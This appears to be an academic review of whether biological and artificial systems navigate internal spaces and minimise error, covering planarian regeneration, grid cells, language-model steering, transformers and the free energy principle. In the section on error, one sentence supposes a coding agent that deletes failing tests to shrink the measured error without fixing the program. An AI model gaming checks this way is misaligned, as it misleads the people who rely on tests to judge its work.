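Fields and Levin argue that observers choose the space, and that the system is one of those observers. Scientists choose whatever space helps them predict an organism, and several choices may be equally useful. But the organism also needs some model of what its own actions do. Fields and Levin suggest that even a simple system could build one by learning which actions cancel which changes in what it senses. If a light drifts to the left and turning left brings it back to the centre, the system can treat both as movements in one space. Babies seem to learn in a similar way when they babble and wave their arms. No organism could model everything it senses, so it should group the quantities that vary together and treat each group as a separate space. Fields and Levin derive this from the minimisation of free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly a system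 predicts what it senses.

The space an observer uses to describe a system need not be the one the system itself uses. Biologists can place coiled shells in a space with three dimensions: how fast the tube widens with each turn, how far it lies from the axis it coils around, and how quickly it moves along that axis. This is a good way to compare shells, but it doesn't show that a snail adjusts three numbers as it grows.

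Hiott (2024), in *Navigability*, uses navigation as the criterion for a cognitive act. An observer must be able to model the act as a path towards a goal, and to model the state space that the path goes through. The relevance of the direction from agent to goal must also not depend on another body. This last condition excludes a hammer, which moves towards the nail only because somebody swings it. A companion paper, *Waymaking*, applies the same idea to mental, physical and virtual surroundings.

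An observer can model almost anything as a path through some space, so Hiott's account relies mainly on its last condition to exclude things that don't think, and that condition is hard to apply. It would presumably exclude the mercury droplet and the thermostat, because experimenters and householders set their direction. A language-model agent seems to fail as well, because its goal comes from whoever writes the prompt. But a courier gets each destination from a parcel label, and couriers think. Hiott could reply that couriers have their own reasons for making deliveries, but then the condition would concern motives more than navigation.

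A more direct way to test whether the system uses the space, or somebody has only plotted it there, is to change the system's position. If the system uses the space, a push along one of the supposed coordinates should change its behaviour as predicted, and an equally strong push in an irrelevant direction should not. That result would show only that the coordinate matters. If the distances matter too, nearby positions should produce similar behaviour, and a gradual push should take the behaviour through the intermediate stages in the right order.

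Fields and Levin say that no outside experiment can determine which spaces a system itself uses. In their view, an experimenter can at most build a model in the experimenter's own terms. But they say that the same limitation applies to the rest of science, so it is no reason to skip the experiment.

### Worms that grow new heads in barium

The best-known example of navigation through transcriptional space is a 2019 experiment by Maya Emmons-Bell, Levin and colleagues. They put *Dugesia japonica* flatworms in a solution of barium, which blocks the potassium channels that nerve cells need to keep a normal voltage. The worms' heads disintegrated, but while still in barium the worms grew new heads that it did not harm. *Regenerative adaptation to electrochemical perturbation in planaria*, an entry in Japan's public DNA data bank (DDBJ), describes the design. After 35 days in barium, when the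 new heads were complete, the experimenters cut them off and measured their RNA. They used three batches of 25 worms and compared them with untreated worms and with worms that had not been fed for 35 days.

Fields and Levin report that the new heads differed from normal ones in "only a handful of transcripts". Planarians don't encounter barium in the wild, so they can't have evolved a specific response to it. Their cells also don't turn over fast enough to try expression patterns at random and keep the ones that work. This leaves open how the cells found the few changes they needed. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the worms as finding a few genes among "tens of thousands of possible moves". Hartl and colleagues take the case to suggest that cells have a general ability to solve problems.

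Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) report a more recent and larger count in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, for which they sequenced worms individually. After 23 days, they collected 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium. They also collected six untreated worms that had stayed whole and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water, since planarians sometimes split in two. In the barium worms, 69 of 39,721 genes were more active than in the whole worms and 63 were less active, for a total of 132 genes, or 0.33%.

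When worms regrew from a tail without barium, the activity of 1,853 genes changed, about 14 times as many. The 2019 study had no control for regeneration, as Kapsetaki and colleagues point out, so some of the changes it found may have come from regrowing a head rather than from surviving barium. Their own control isn't a perfect match, because a tail has to rebuild much more of the body than a worm that has lost only its head.

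The 2019 experimenters did change some of the coordinates. The adapted heads had more of an ion channel called TRPM, and blocking TRPM channels reversed the adaptation. Blocking chloride or calcium channels let heads survive their first exposure to barium. So the worms pass the first part of the test for a few coordinates, though ion channels would matter in any account of barium poisoning. There is no comparable evidence that the cells use distances in transcriptional space. Nor can anyone follow a worm's route through that space, because measuring its RNA requires grinding up the worm.

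Fields and Levin suggest an explanation that makes a long search through that space less likely. The cells may register barium as a change in membrane voltage, a kind of problem planarians may already have evolved a way to solve, and respond with a single set of changes. In that case, the cells use something closer to a single number than to the biologists' space of tens of thousands of dimensions. The worms would need no general ability to solve problems, and any efficiency score that compares them with a random search of the larger space would be too high.

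Ten of the 12 barium worms ended up with similar expression patterns, and the other two may form a second group. Kapsetaki and colleagues interpret the groups as two attractors in the space of solutions. But the worms were clones living in the same conditions, so a built-in response would also make them end up alike. Some worms died in the barium, and the researchers sequenced only those that had fully regrown, so any unsuccessful routes are missing from the data. Blocking the usual solution from the start, for example by suppressing the gene for TRPM, would be more informative. If some worms then found another way to survive, that would suggest they can navigate rather than rely on a single stored response.

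### Sixfold signals in the brain

Mammals have neurons called *grid cells*, which are a candidate for the part of the brain that supplies the space. Each grid cell fires at many places as the animal moves about. These places form a triangular lattice, so six directions of travel, 60 degrees apart, line up with it. Brain scanners can't pick out single cells, so researchers look for activity that rises and falls six times as the direction of travel turns through a full circle. Whittington and McCaffary call this a "putative" marker of grid cells.

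The marker also appears when people only think about change. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the experiment that made this idea popular, published by Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues in 2016. People learned a "space" of birds with different neck and leg lengths, in which certain birds were paired with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol it would lead to. The direction of travel was the ratio between the changes in leg and neck length, and brain activity showed the sixfold pattern. Whittington and McCaffary list similar findings for smells, social hierarchies and rewards that vary in size and probability. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* found the pattern in the entorhinal cortex, where mammals have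 grid cells, and in parts of the frontal lobe. But the vowel study found no dominant sixfold symmetry in people listening to one vowel turn into another.

The experimenters supplied the bird space and trained people to use it. Emotions are a better test because people already know how emotions relate to each other. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, scanned people's brains as they followed changes in how pleasant and how intense an emotion was, shown as either morphing faces or sequences of phrases. A region low in the front of the brain showed the sixfold pattern for both faces and phrases, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on what faces look like. The pattern was independent of participants' behaviour, but signals of distance in the same region predicted their judgements from trial to trial.

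None of these studies changed the signal to see what would happen. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* comes closer, because its participants had to apply what they had learned to a rotated version of the task. They did so quickly, and the grid-like signal in the parietal cortex also rotated, but it lagged behind their behaviour. If people needed the rotated signal to transfer what they knew, the signal should have rotated before their behaviour changed. Scanners need many trials to detect the pattern, which might explain some of the delay, but the result still weakens the case that the signal guides behaviour.

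Whittington and McCaffary's account of coordinates suggests that disrupting the grid-like signal would be a suitable intervention. Someone who has coordinates can work out the direct route between two places without having travelled it. The disruption should therefore impair people's judgements about pairs of concepts they have never compared, but not about pairs they have practised.

### Steering a language model from Monday to Thursday

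With language models, researchers can run the whole test, because they can read and change every number inside the model. At each layer, the model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which is the text's position in an *embedding space*. The usual intervention, *steering*, adds a second list of numbers to the first, which moves that position in a chosen direction.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) sets out a careful version for the direction, d, that separates one human language from another. The researchers push the model's state h along d by varying amounts. In a separate experiment they remove the language coordinate and leave everything else alone, by computing

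h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d,

where μ is a reference state and d has length one. As a control, they push equally hard in random directions, which in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to d. If random pushes had the same effect as pushes along d, there would be nothing special about d.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports interventions on 23 models' tendency to repeat themselves. Changing the selected coordinates changed the amount of repetition, but in several cases larger changes added nothing further or slightly reversed the effect. The coordinates seem to describe the space accurately only over short distances.

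In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also tested the distances. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the model's internal states for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop in the order of the week. Then they moved the model's state from one day to another in 50 steps and recorded the probability of each answer. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some tasks, around the midpoint, unrelated words became more likely than any valid answer.

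Distance along the curve also matched the model's behaviour better than straight-line distance did. For questions about people's ages, the distance between two internal states correlated with the difference between the resulting answers at 0.999 when measured along the curve and 0.36 when measured in a straight line. For months the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53, and for weekdays 0.99 and 0.89. In the example of genes A and B, the observer was free to choose the distance, but here an experiment can favour one distance over another.

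Some of the orderly behaviour is a product of the method, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday. The reverse experiment is more convincing, because Wurgaft and colleagues searched for internal states that would make the answers change in a natural order, and the states they found traced the same curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives independent support from a task in which the model's predictions should follow a particular statistical distribution. Steering in a straight line took the predictions far from that distribution, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer.

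The model clearly uses this space, but that doesn't mean it navigates through it. The researchers chose the destination and made every move, and the model only answered from each position they put it in. To test for navigation, they would have to push the model's state off course partway through a task and see whether its later processing brought it back.

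## Error minimisation as the common rule

Hartl and colleagues' principle has two parts. The first is error minimisation, in which a navigator that drifts off course reduces the deviation. The second is *remapping*, in which the system updates its internal space to take in what it has learned. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, does this when it forms a new map of unfamiliar surroundings. Their other examples are the immune system, which recombines gene segments to make antibodies against germs it has never met, and the visual cortex of blind people, which comes to represent sounds.

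Other examples blur the distinction between moving through a space and remapping it. Flatworms in barium are described as moving through transcriptional space, but the same change in gene expression is also presented as a case of remapping that space. The two should have different consequences. Suppose a worm that has adapted to barium goes back to clean water until its gene expression returns to normal. A second dose should affect it exactly as the first did if the worm had only moved, but differently, perhaps by doing less damage, if it had remapped the space.

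### What the error is, and what computes it

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial, so it is easy to identify the error, what computes it and where the goal is. If several kinds of AI system also minimise error, as Hartl and colleagues claim, it should be possible to identify all three in each of them.

The tool-using agent comes closest to the thermostat. When it repairs a program, the error is the list of failing tests, which the test software computes, and the prompt and tests define the goal. If an edit raises the number of failing tests from two to five, the agent can detect this and undo the edit. But it can also shorten the list by deleting a failing test, which reduces the measured error without fixing the program, much as holding a match under a thermostat's sensor stops the heating without warming the room.

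*Diffusion models*, which generate most AI images, work by removing noise. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. During generation, the error is therefore the network's own estimate of the noise, with no true value to check it against. The goal region is the set of images that resemble the training data and fit the prompt.

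Suppose a diffusion network is trained on single numbers instead of pictures. The training data contained only the values 0 and 10, equally often, and the noise now has a standard deviation of 2. For a sample at 4, an ideal network estimates a clean value of 0.8, so it corrects downwards. If someone moves the sample to 6, the estimate becomes 9.2 and the network corrects upwards. It reaches a valid value either way, but not necessarily the one it was approaching before the disturbance. Hartl and colleagues say that diffusion "actually models" biological development, but a salamander that loses a leg regrows a leg rather than some other plausible body part.

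A *neural cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that each run a copy of the same small neural network. Each cell reads its neighbours' states and updates its own. During training, software compares the pattern that grows with a target pattern and adjusts the network's numerical weights. After training, the grid can grow the pattern from a single cell, and some versions can regrow it after damage. The target is then only implicit in the weights, and nothing computes the difference between it and the pattern.

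This weakens Hartl and colleagues' argument that regeneration in living tissue implies an internal model of the target shape and a mechanism for detecting deviations from it. The automaton regenerates without a separate mechanism for detecting deviations, and it has a model of the target only if its weights count as one.

### Does a transformer correct errors?

Most language models are *transformers*, which are the hardest case for the principle. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a position in its embedding space. In a *forward pass*, the tokens go through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* compares a token with those before it and adds a weighted mixture of their information to its position. For example, in a sentence about a tired animal, the position of the word "it" then reflects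 both "animal" and "tired".

Hartl and colleagues regard this as error correction because attention is mathematically equivalent to retrieval in a modern Hopfield network. Such a network stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape, and when it receives a damaged pattern it moves downhill to the nearest stored one. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) makes the comparison more exact. If x is a token's position and E is an energy that depends on x and the tokens so far, the layer computes

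x_new = x − ∇E(x),

which is one step down the slope of E. But this holds only if the layer reuses the same weights for jobs that an ordinary transformer gives separate weights. For ordinary attention, *YuriiFormer* (2026) has to include two more transformations that the model learns in training. In general, nothing prevents these from turning a downhill step into an uphill one.

Even a layer that moves exactly downhill takes only one step before the next layer takes over, usually with different weights and so a different landscape. Engineers can avoid this by using the same weights at every step. *NRGPT* (2025) describes a language model that repeatedly moves down an energy landscape, and *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) describes each of that model's steps as very close to a transformer layer with fixed weights. Repeated steps may still end in a valley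 that isn't the lowest. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025), which also treats attention as a downhill step, notes that its energy is non-convex and so allows this.

A ball in a bowl rolls downhill without a set point, so going downhill would not make the model a thermostat. A thermostat keeps the same set point between corrections and continues until the error is gone. A transformer stops after a fixed number of layers, however poor its answer, and its layers have no correct answer to compare it with.

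During training, software compares the language model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Hartl and colleagues suggest that many systems use the same or similar rules for learning and for running, but a standard transformer does not. The procedure that corrects its weights stops when training ends, and nothing compares its predictions with a true next token when people use it.

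The steering experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues also count against error correction. When they pushed the model's state towards Thursday, it output "Thursday", so the later layers did not undo the push. Hartl and colleagues could reply that the push changed the model's goal and not its position, like turning the thermostat's dial. To settle this, an experimenter would have to identify which of the model's internal numbers represent its goal and disturb only the others.

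Hartl and colleagues call the architecture "strictly feedforward" and say that it rebuilds its internal representations at every step. A loop exists only when the model's output becomes part of its next input. When a model writes out its reasoning, a mistake in one sentence becomes part of the input for the next, where the model can correct it, so written reasoning is a much better candidate for error correction than a single forward pass.

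### One quantity for perception and action

Hartl and colleagues also discuss *world models*, which a system uses to predict what it will sense next and revises when the predictions are wrong. The error here is the difference between what the system predicted and what it sensed, rather than the distance from a goal, as in a thermostat. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* combines both kinds of error into one quantity, and Hartl and colleagues present the principle as the formal version of their rule.

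The *surprise* of a sensory reading is the negative logarithm of its probability under the organism's model, so unlikely readings have high surprise. Calculating it exactly means averaging over every possible cause of the reading. *Variational free energy* is an upper limit on surprise that is easier to calculate. Despite its name, it is not a physical free energy, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out. If o is the reading, x is its hidden cause and q is the organism's current belief about x, then

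F = −log p(o) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | o)].

The first term is the surprise. The second is the gap between the organism's belief and the best possible belief given the reading, and it is never negative. F also equals the average, under q, of log q(x) − log p(x, o). Calculating this average requires only the belief and the model.

Beni and Friston give the example of an organism that is warmer than it expected to be. It can accept that it is hot, or it can look for shade. To put numbers on this, suppose that the animal's model expects a body temperature of 37 degrees with a variance of 1, and that its sensor adds random error with a variance of 1. Let its belief be a bell curve centred on a best guess m, with the ideal variance of ½. Then

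F = ½(o − m)² + ½(m − 37)² + 1.27.

At the start the sensor reads 39, but the animal's best guess is still 37.

| | Reading | Best guess | Surprise | Gap | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 39 | 37 | 2.27 | 1.00 | 3.27 |
| After perception alone | 39 | 38 | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 |
| After action alone | 37 | 37 | 1.27 | 0 | 1.27 |

Perception moves the guess to 38, halfway between the reading and the expectation. This closes the gap but does not change the surprise. Action, such as walking into the shade until the sensor reads 37, reduces the surprise.

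In this model, 37 is both the temperature the animal expects and its set point. How firmly it expects 37 determines whether it revises its guess about its temperature or changes the temperature itself. If the variance of that expectation is 0.01 instead of 1, the best guess moves only to 37.02, and the animal has to act to remove almost all the avoidable free energy. An animal that only revised its guess would overheat even though the guess was accurate. An organism can therefore reduce its free energy without getting closer to its goal.

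Variational free energy concerns readings the animal already has. Choosing between plans requires *expected free energy*, which *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) links to "future-directed, goal-seeking behavior". It is roughly the average surprise of the readings a plan would lead to, minus the information the animal should gain. The overheated animal can predict the temperature at a familiar tree. Entering an unexplored burrow is riskier, but could have lower expected free energy if the animal would learn enough by doing so.

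### From persisting to inferring

These calculations show what minimising free energy would involve, but not that cells or anything else do it. For that, Friston has a general argument. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, apply it to any thing in a *nonequilibrium steady state*, which means that its overall statistics stay constant while energy flows through it, as in a candle flame. In their view, any such thing "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". The argument runs as follows:

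1. Anything that persists has a Markov blanket.
2. The behaviour of anything with a Markov blanket reduces its free energy, at least on average.
3. Reducing free energy amounts to making inferences about the outside world.
4. One rule therefore governs everything that persists, including cells, animals and machines.

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside it statistically independent of what is outside. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate this with a motion-sensitive burglar alarm that a neighbour's cat can also set off. If you already know that something moved, finding out that it was the cat tells you nothing more about whether the alarm rang. For a cell, the blanket would be the state of its membrane, made up of sensory states, which the inside does not directly affect, and active states,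 which the outside does not directly affect.

#### Does everything that persists have a blanket?

A physical boundary between inside and outside may not separate them statistically. Suppose a pore in a cell's membrane opens briefly, lets some ions out and closes again. There are now fewer ions inside and more outside, but the membrane's present state does not reveal this. The inside and outside would therefore remain correlated even if that state were known exactly.

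Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that the inside and the outside of a system can stay correlated when the senses and actions are fixed, even if they affect each other only through those senses and actions. Their example has one variable for each of the four parts, and with the values they chose, the remaining correlation is about 0.15.

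In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how common exact blankets are in weakly connected linear systems, the simplest that can behave as the argument requires. Few of these systems had one. The exceptions included systems where influence ran around the loop in only one direction, and systems where any two parts influenced each other equally. The rest of the argument also requires this equal influence, which Aguilera and colleagues think is rare in living things because organisms and their surroundings affect each other unequally.

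Friston and colleagues agree that a physical interface does not guarantee a Markov blanket, but reply that the principle applies only to systems with both. This avoids the counterexamples by covering fewer systems. Other defenders widen the definition of a blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) argues that essentially all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense" as the number of variables grows. It also describes "soft" blankets that let some influence through. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many objections to an earlier focus on fixed blankets, and proposes blankets that can move, to cover flames and organisms.

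*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) offers a more promising reply, which deals with the pore directly. It accepts much of the mathematics of Aguilera and colleagues, but conjectures that the principle works if it concerns whole histories instead of momentary states. Beni and Friston define blankets in terms of such histories. The membrane's whole history includes the pore opening, so the leftover correlation would disappear once that history is known. The drawback is that nearly anything that interacts with its surroundings only through its surface would then have a blanket, presumably including a stone.

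#### Does its behaviour reduce free energy?

Noise keeps pushing a system into new states. If its statistics still stay the same, something must bring it back from improbable states to probable ones. Friston's derivation expresses this by splitting the system's motion in state z into two parts,

f(z) = −Γ∇S(z) + Q∇S(z),

where S(z) is the surprise of the state. The first part goes downhill on surprise, at a rate set by the strength of the noise, Γ. The second circulates without changing the surprise, as a planet can orbit without getting closer to its star. Here, surprise depends only on how often the system itself visits each state, so a marble jiggling in a bowl also tends to reduce it.

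The step from this surprise to free energy requires restrictions on the circulation. Biehl and colleagues show that one version of these restrictions describes a strange organism, whose senses can't directly affect its inside and whose actions can't directly affect the outside. Influence has to pass from the outside to the senses, then to the actions and then to the inside. Friston and colleagues reply that this is a special case, though it may be common where parts affect only their near neighbours, and they offer a more general form.

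Aguilera and colleagues object, more seriously, that the derivation ignores history. For each state of the boundary, it averages the motion over all the occasions on which that state occurs, whatever happened beforehand. In simulations, the real behaviour of a system had a regular structure, while a variable that followed this average drifted at random. In another example, the system spiralled in towards a resting point, but the average motion pointed away from that point.

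Friston and colleagues claim only that the system reduces free energy on average, but this last example is a problem for that claim too. Aguilera and colleagues compare the claim to saying that organisms maximise the number of genes they pass on. Even if that is true of a population on average, it is little help in predicting what one animal with its own history will do next.

#### Is that inference?

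The argument pairs each average internal state with a probability distribution over outside states, called a belief. Biehl and colleagues show that the gap between the belief and the correct distribution can be arbitrarily large. Friston and colleagues find this "unremarkable", because free energy only has to be an upper limit on surprise, and their approximation only requires the gap to change slowly. But if that counts as inference, a system can infer the state of the world while being badly wrong about it, like a thermometer that registers every rise and fall in temperature but always reads 50 degrees too high.

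In newer versions of the argument, the belief depends on the most likely internal state for each state of the boundary. Biehl and colleagues note that the belief then can't contain more information about the outside than the boundary does. It is therefore unclear why the belief should belong to the cell's interior rather than its membrane.

Bruineberg and colleagues think the whole argument rests on mistaking a statistical tool for a physical boundary. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to simplify reasoning about many variables at once. They call a blanket used this way, as part of somebody's model, a "Pearl blanket". A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be part of the world and to mark where an organism ends. A neuroscientist can use Bayesian inference to estimate brain activity from a scanner's readings, but that doesn't show that the brain makes inferences. Friston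 would need further philosophical premises to show that it does, and the success of the mathematics can't establish them.

Several commentaries take the criticism further. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) describes the blanket as "in the eye of the beholder". Spector and Graham (2022) object that the principle, as Bruineberg and colleagues present it, does not specify which variables to use, large-scale or small-scale. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket can determine where a mind ends.

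*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) offers the defence that treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries lie on a continuum. That may well describe how scientists use them. But blankets must be real boundaries for the argument to show that cells themselves make inferences.

### What would break the rule

To violate the free energy principle, a system would have to persist while moving steadily towards states that are improbable for it. No such system can exist, because a system's probable states are by definition the ones it spends most of its time in. Friston has said that the principle is a mathematical construct, and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) takes this to mean that falsifiability is not a clear goal for the principle.

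Even if every step of the argument worked, it would support only the descriptive reading. The same mathematics could describe a bacterium, a rat and an AI agent without identifying any mechanism they share, and it would also describe a flame. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* gives a still more general description, which covers both Friston's models and natural selection.

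The principle does not support the kind reading either, even by Friston's own account. Beni and Friston say that evolution reduces free energy without having goals as people do. In their view, a system must also minimise expected free energy to have human-like agency. A bacterium that responds only to recent changes in concentration would presumably not qualify, but an AI agent that compares several plans before choosing one might.

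Specific theories based on the principle can still be false. Biehl and colleagues exempt from their criticism any model that simply assumes an agent minimises free energy. *Active inference* is the theory that organisms perceive and act by minimising free energy, and researchers are trying to distinguish its predictions from those of rival theories. But some of its details distinguish between systems that Hartl and colleagues want to unite. According to *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption* (2026), the brain adjusts its beliefs step by step, whereas many artificial networks go from input to estimate in a single step. A transformer's forward pass looks more like the single-step method.

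Hartl and colleagues say that their principle adds to Friston's by describing how the internal models of complex systems should be built. Their most specific proposal is that all cognitive systems might share a set point near *criticality*, the border between order and disorder, where a small disturbance can have large effects. They suggest that, under stress, parts of a living system move towards this border, remap, and then return to stability.

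An experiment could show this proposal to be false, which makes it more useful than the general principle. Researchers could put worms in barium, or give an artificial network a new task, and check whether internal activity approaches criticality before the worms or network adapt. Hartl and colleagues cite evidence that brains operate near criticality, but warn that training an artificial network near criticality can destabilise its learning.

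## What internal structure reliable goal-seeking requires

Friston argues from the fact that a system persists, while control engineers and AI researchers have developed an argument from the fact that a system succeeds. If anything that reliably reaches its goals must contain certain internal structure, then every cell, rat and AI agent that reliably reaches its goals contains it, whatever it is made of. This would be the best support the mechanistic reading could have, since nobody would need to inspect the inside of each system to check. Several theorems have this form, but they cover different kinds of success and prove different structures necessary.

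### How a bacterium resets its sensor

The receptors of *E. coli* switch between an active and an inactive state, and the cell tumbles more often when more of them are active. Attractant makes them less active, and methyl groups make them more active. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups, and another, CheB, removes them. In 1997, Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Modeling Escherichia coli chemotaxis* presents, in which CheR works at a constant rate and CheB acts only on active receptors. If A is the fraction of receptors that are active and m is the average number of methyl groups on each, then

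dm/dt = r − bA = b(A₀ − A), with A₀ = r/b,

where r is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups and b measures how fast CheB removes them. A₀ is the set point, the activity at which the two enzymes cancel out. The change in m over any period is b times the sum of the errors (A₀ − A) during that period, so the methyl groups keep a running total of past errors. Engineers call this *integral feedback*.

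To follow one step change in attractant, suppose r is 0.02 and b is 0.04 per second, so the set point is 0.5. Suppose also that A = 0.5m − s, where s is the effect of the attractant. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not measurements.

| | Attractant effect (s) | Methyl groups (m) | Activity (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Just after | 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
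| 50 seconds later | 0.8 | 2.38 | 0.39 |
| Long after | 0.8 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The sudden drop in activity makes the cell tumble less. Methyl groups then build up until activity returns to exactly 0.5. Biologists call this return *exact* or *perfect adaptation*.

Exact adaptation doesn't depend on careful tuning. If the cell makes twice as much CheB, the set point falls to 0.25, but activity still returns to it exactly after every step. Uri Alon and colleagues confirmed experimentally that adaptation stays precise when the amounts of the proteins change dramatically. But if receptors also lose methyl groups spontaneously, at a rate of 0.005m per second, activity settles at 0.30 when s is 0.5 and at 0.24 when s is 0.8. The number of methyl groups can then stop changing while some error remains, so the cell no longer adapts exactly.

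Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) argue in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that any system that adapts exactly, even when its parts vary, needs some form of integral feedback. According to Xiao and Doyle, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, integral feedback is both necessary and sufficient for such adaptation in a large class of nonlinear systems. This requirement doesn't depend on particular proteins. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) report in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* that most bacteria have several versions of the *E. coli* proteins and more complex pathways, but those that adapt exactly and robustly would also need integral feedback.

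The requirement applies strictly only when adaptation must be exact. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough. If the leak in the example were ten times smaller, activity would settle at 0.476 or 0.468, depending on the attractant. A difference that small might not matter to the cell.

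### The same controller in a car

A car's cruise control can use integral feedback too. Suppose a hill would slow the car by 10 km/h if the throttle stayed where it was. A simple controller opens the throttle in proportion to the error, and recovers 4 km/h for each 1 km/h of error. The car settles 2 km/h below the chosen speed, because the controller adds no extra throttle when there is no error. An integral controller adds up the error over time and keeps opening the throttle until the car is back at the chosen speed.

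Sontag points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that cruise control should ideally keep a driver from noticing a hill at all, while a cell needs to detect a change in its surroundings before returning to normal.

Receptor activity returns exactly to the set point only if the concentration stays constant, which it doesn't while the cell swims up a gradient. In the example, if s rises steadily by 0.002 per second, activity settles at 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the cell tumbles less for as long as it climbs. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) make the general point in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a cell's own movements can keep its sensor away from the resting state while it navigates.

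A second integrator could remove that remaining error, but then a cell swimming steadily up the gradient would tumble as often as one making no progress. So the structure that the theorem requires keeps the sensor usable, while navigation depends on the error that the feedback leaves.

### Internal models that consist of one number

The result about bacteria is a case of the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. A controller that exactly cancels a class of outside signals must contain a part that can generate those signals itself. For constant signals, this part is a stored number that stays the same unless an error changes it. For a signal that rises and falls with frequency ω, it is an oscillator with the same frequency, such as

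dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −ω²x₁.

Sontag suggests that the body clocks that follow day and night might be internal models of this kind.

Francis and Wonham assumed that the system divides into a controller and the thing it controls, and that control must still work when the controlled part is altered arbitrarily. Some such condition is necessary, because otherwise a device whose output is always zero would count as cancelling every signal without modelling any of them. Sontag drops both assumptions and instead requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the signal. Under some technical conditions on the equations and the signals, a change of variables then reveals a part of the system that is driven only by the output and can generate every signal in the class.

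The change of variables makes this conclusion weaker than it sounds. Take the leaky cell, and suppose that attractant also speeds up the addition of methyl groups directly, by 0.01s per second. This happens to cancel the effect of the leak, so activity always returns to 0.4. A biochemist would find three processes acting on the methyl groups, and none of them would be a running total of errors. But since s = 0.5m − A, the terms in m cancel, leaving

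dm/dt = 0.05(0.4 − A),

which is integral feedback. If the 0.01 became 0.012, adaptation would no longer be exact. The equations of this finely tuned cell contain an integrator, but there isn't a separate part that an experimenter could remove or adjust. The mechanistic reading needs parts that an experimenter can interfere with, so robust adaptation is better evidence for it than exact adaptation alone.

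*Regulation without calibration* (2025) notes that disciplines differ significantly in what they mean by "internal model" and how they use the idea. In the bacterium, the term means that the methyl groups can hold any constant value. The methyl groups don't predict what will happen if the cell swims left, so they aren't a world model.

### Every good regulator

The title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby makes a much broader claim, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their *good regulator theorem*, a regulator is something that responds to the state of a system to keep the outcome as predictable as possible. For example, a caretaker might turn a building's heating up on cold days and down on mild ones to keep the rooms at the same temperature. The simplest of the best regulators always give the same response to the same state. Conant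 and Ashby took that match between states and responses to be a model of the system.

The theorem proves less than the title claims. Suppose that two boilers heat a building equally well. A caretaker who tosses a coin each cold morning to choose one regulates the temperature perfectly, but the choice doesn't depend only on the weather. The theorem excludes such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". Even a simple regulator's "model" may contain no information about the weather, because if one setting suits every kind of weather, the best regulator could always use that setting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, therefore don't count a fixed rule of response as meaningful evidence of a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

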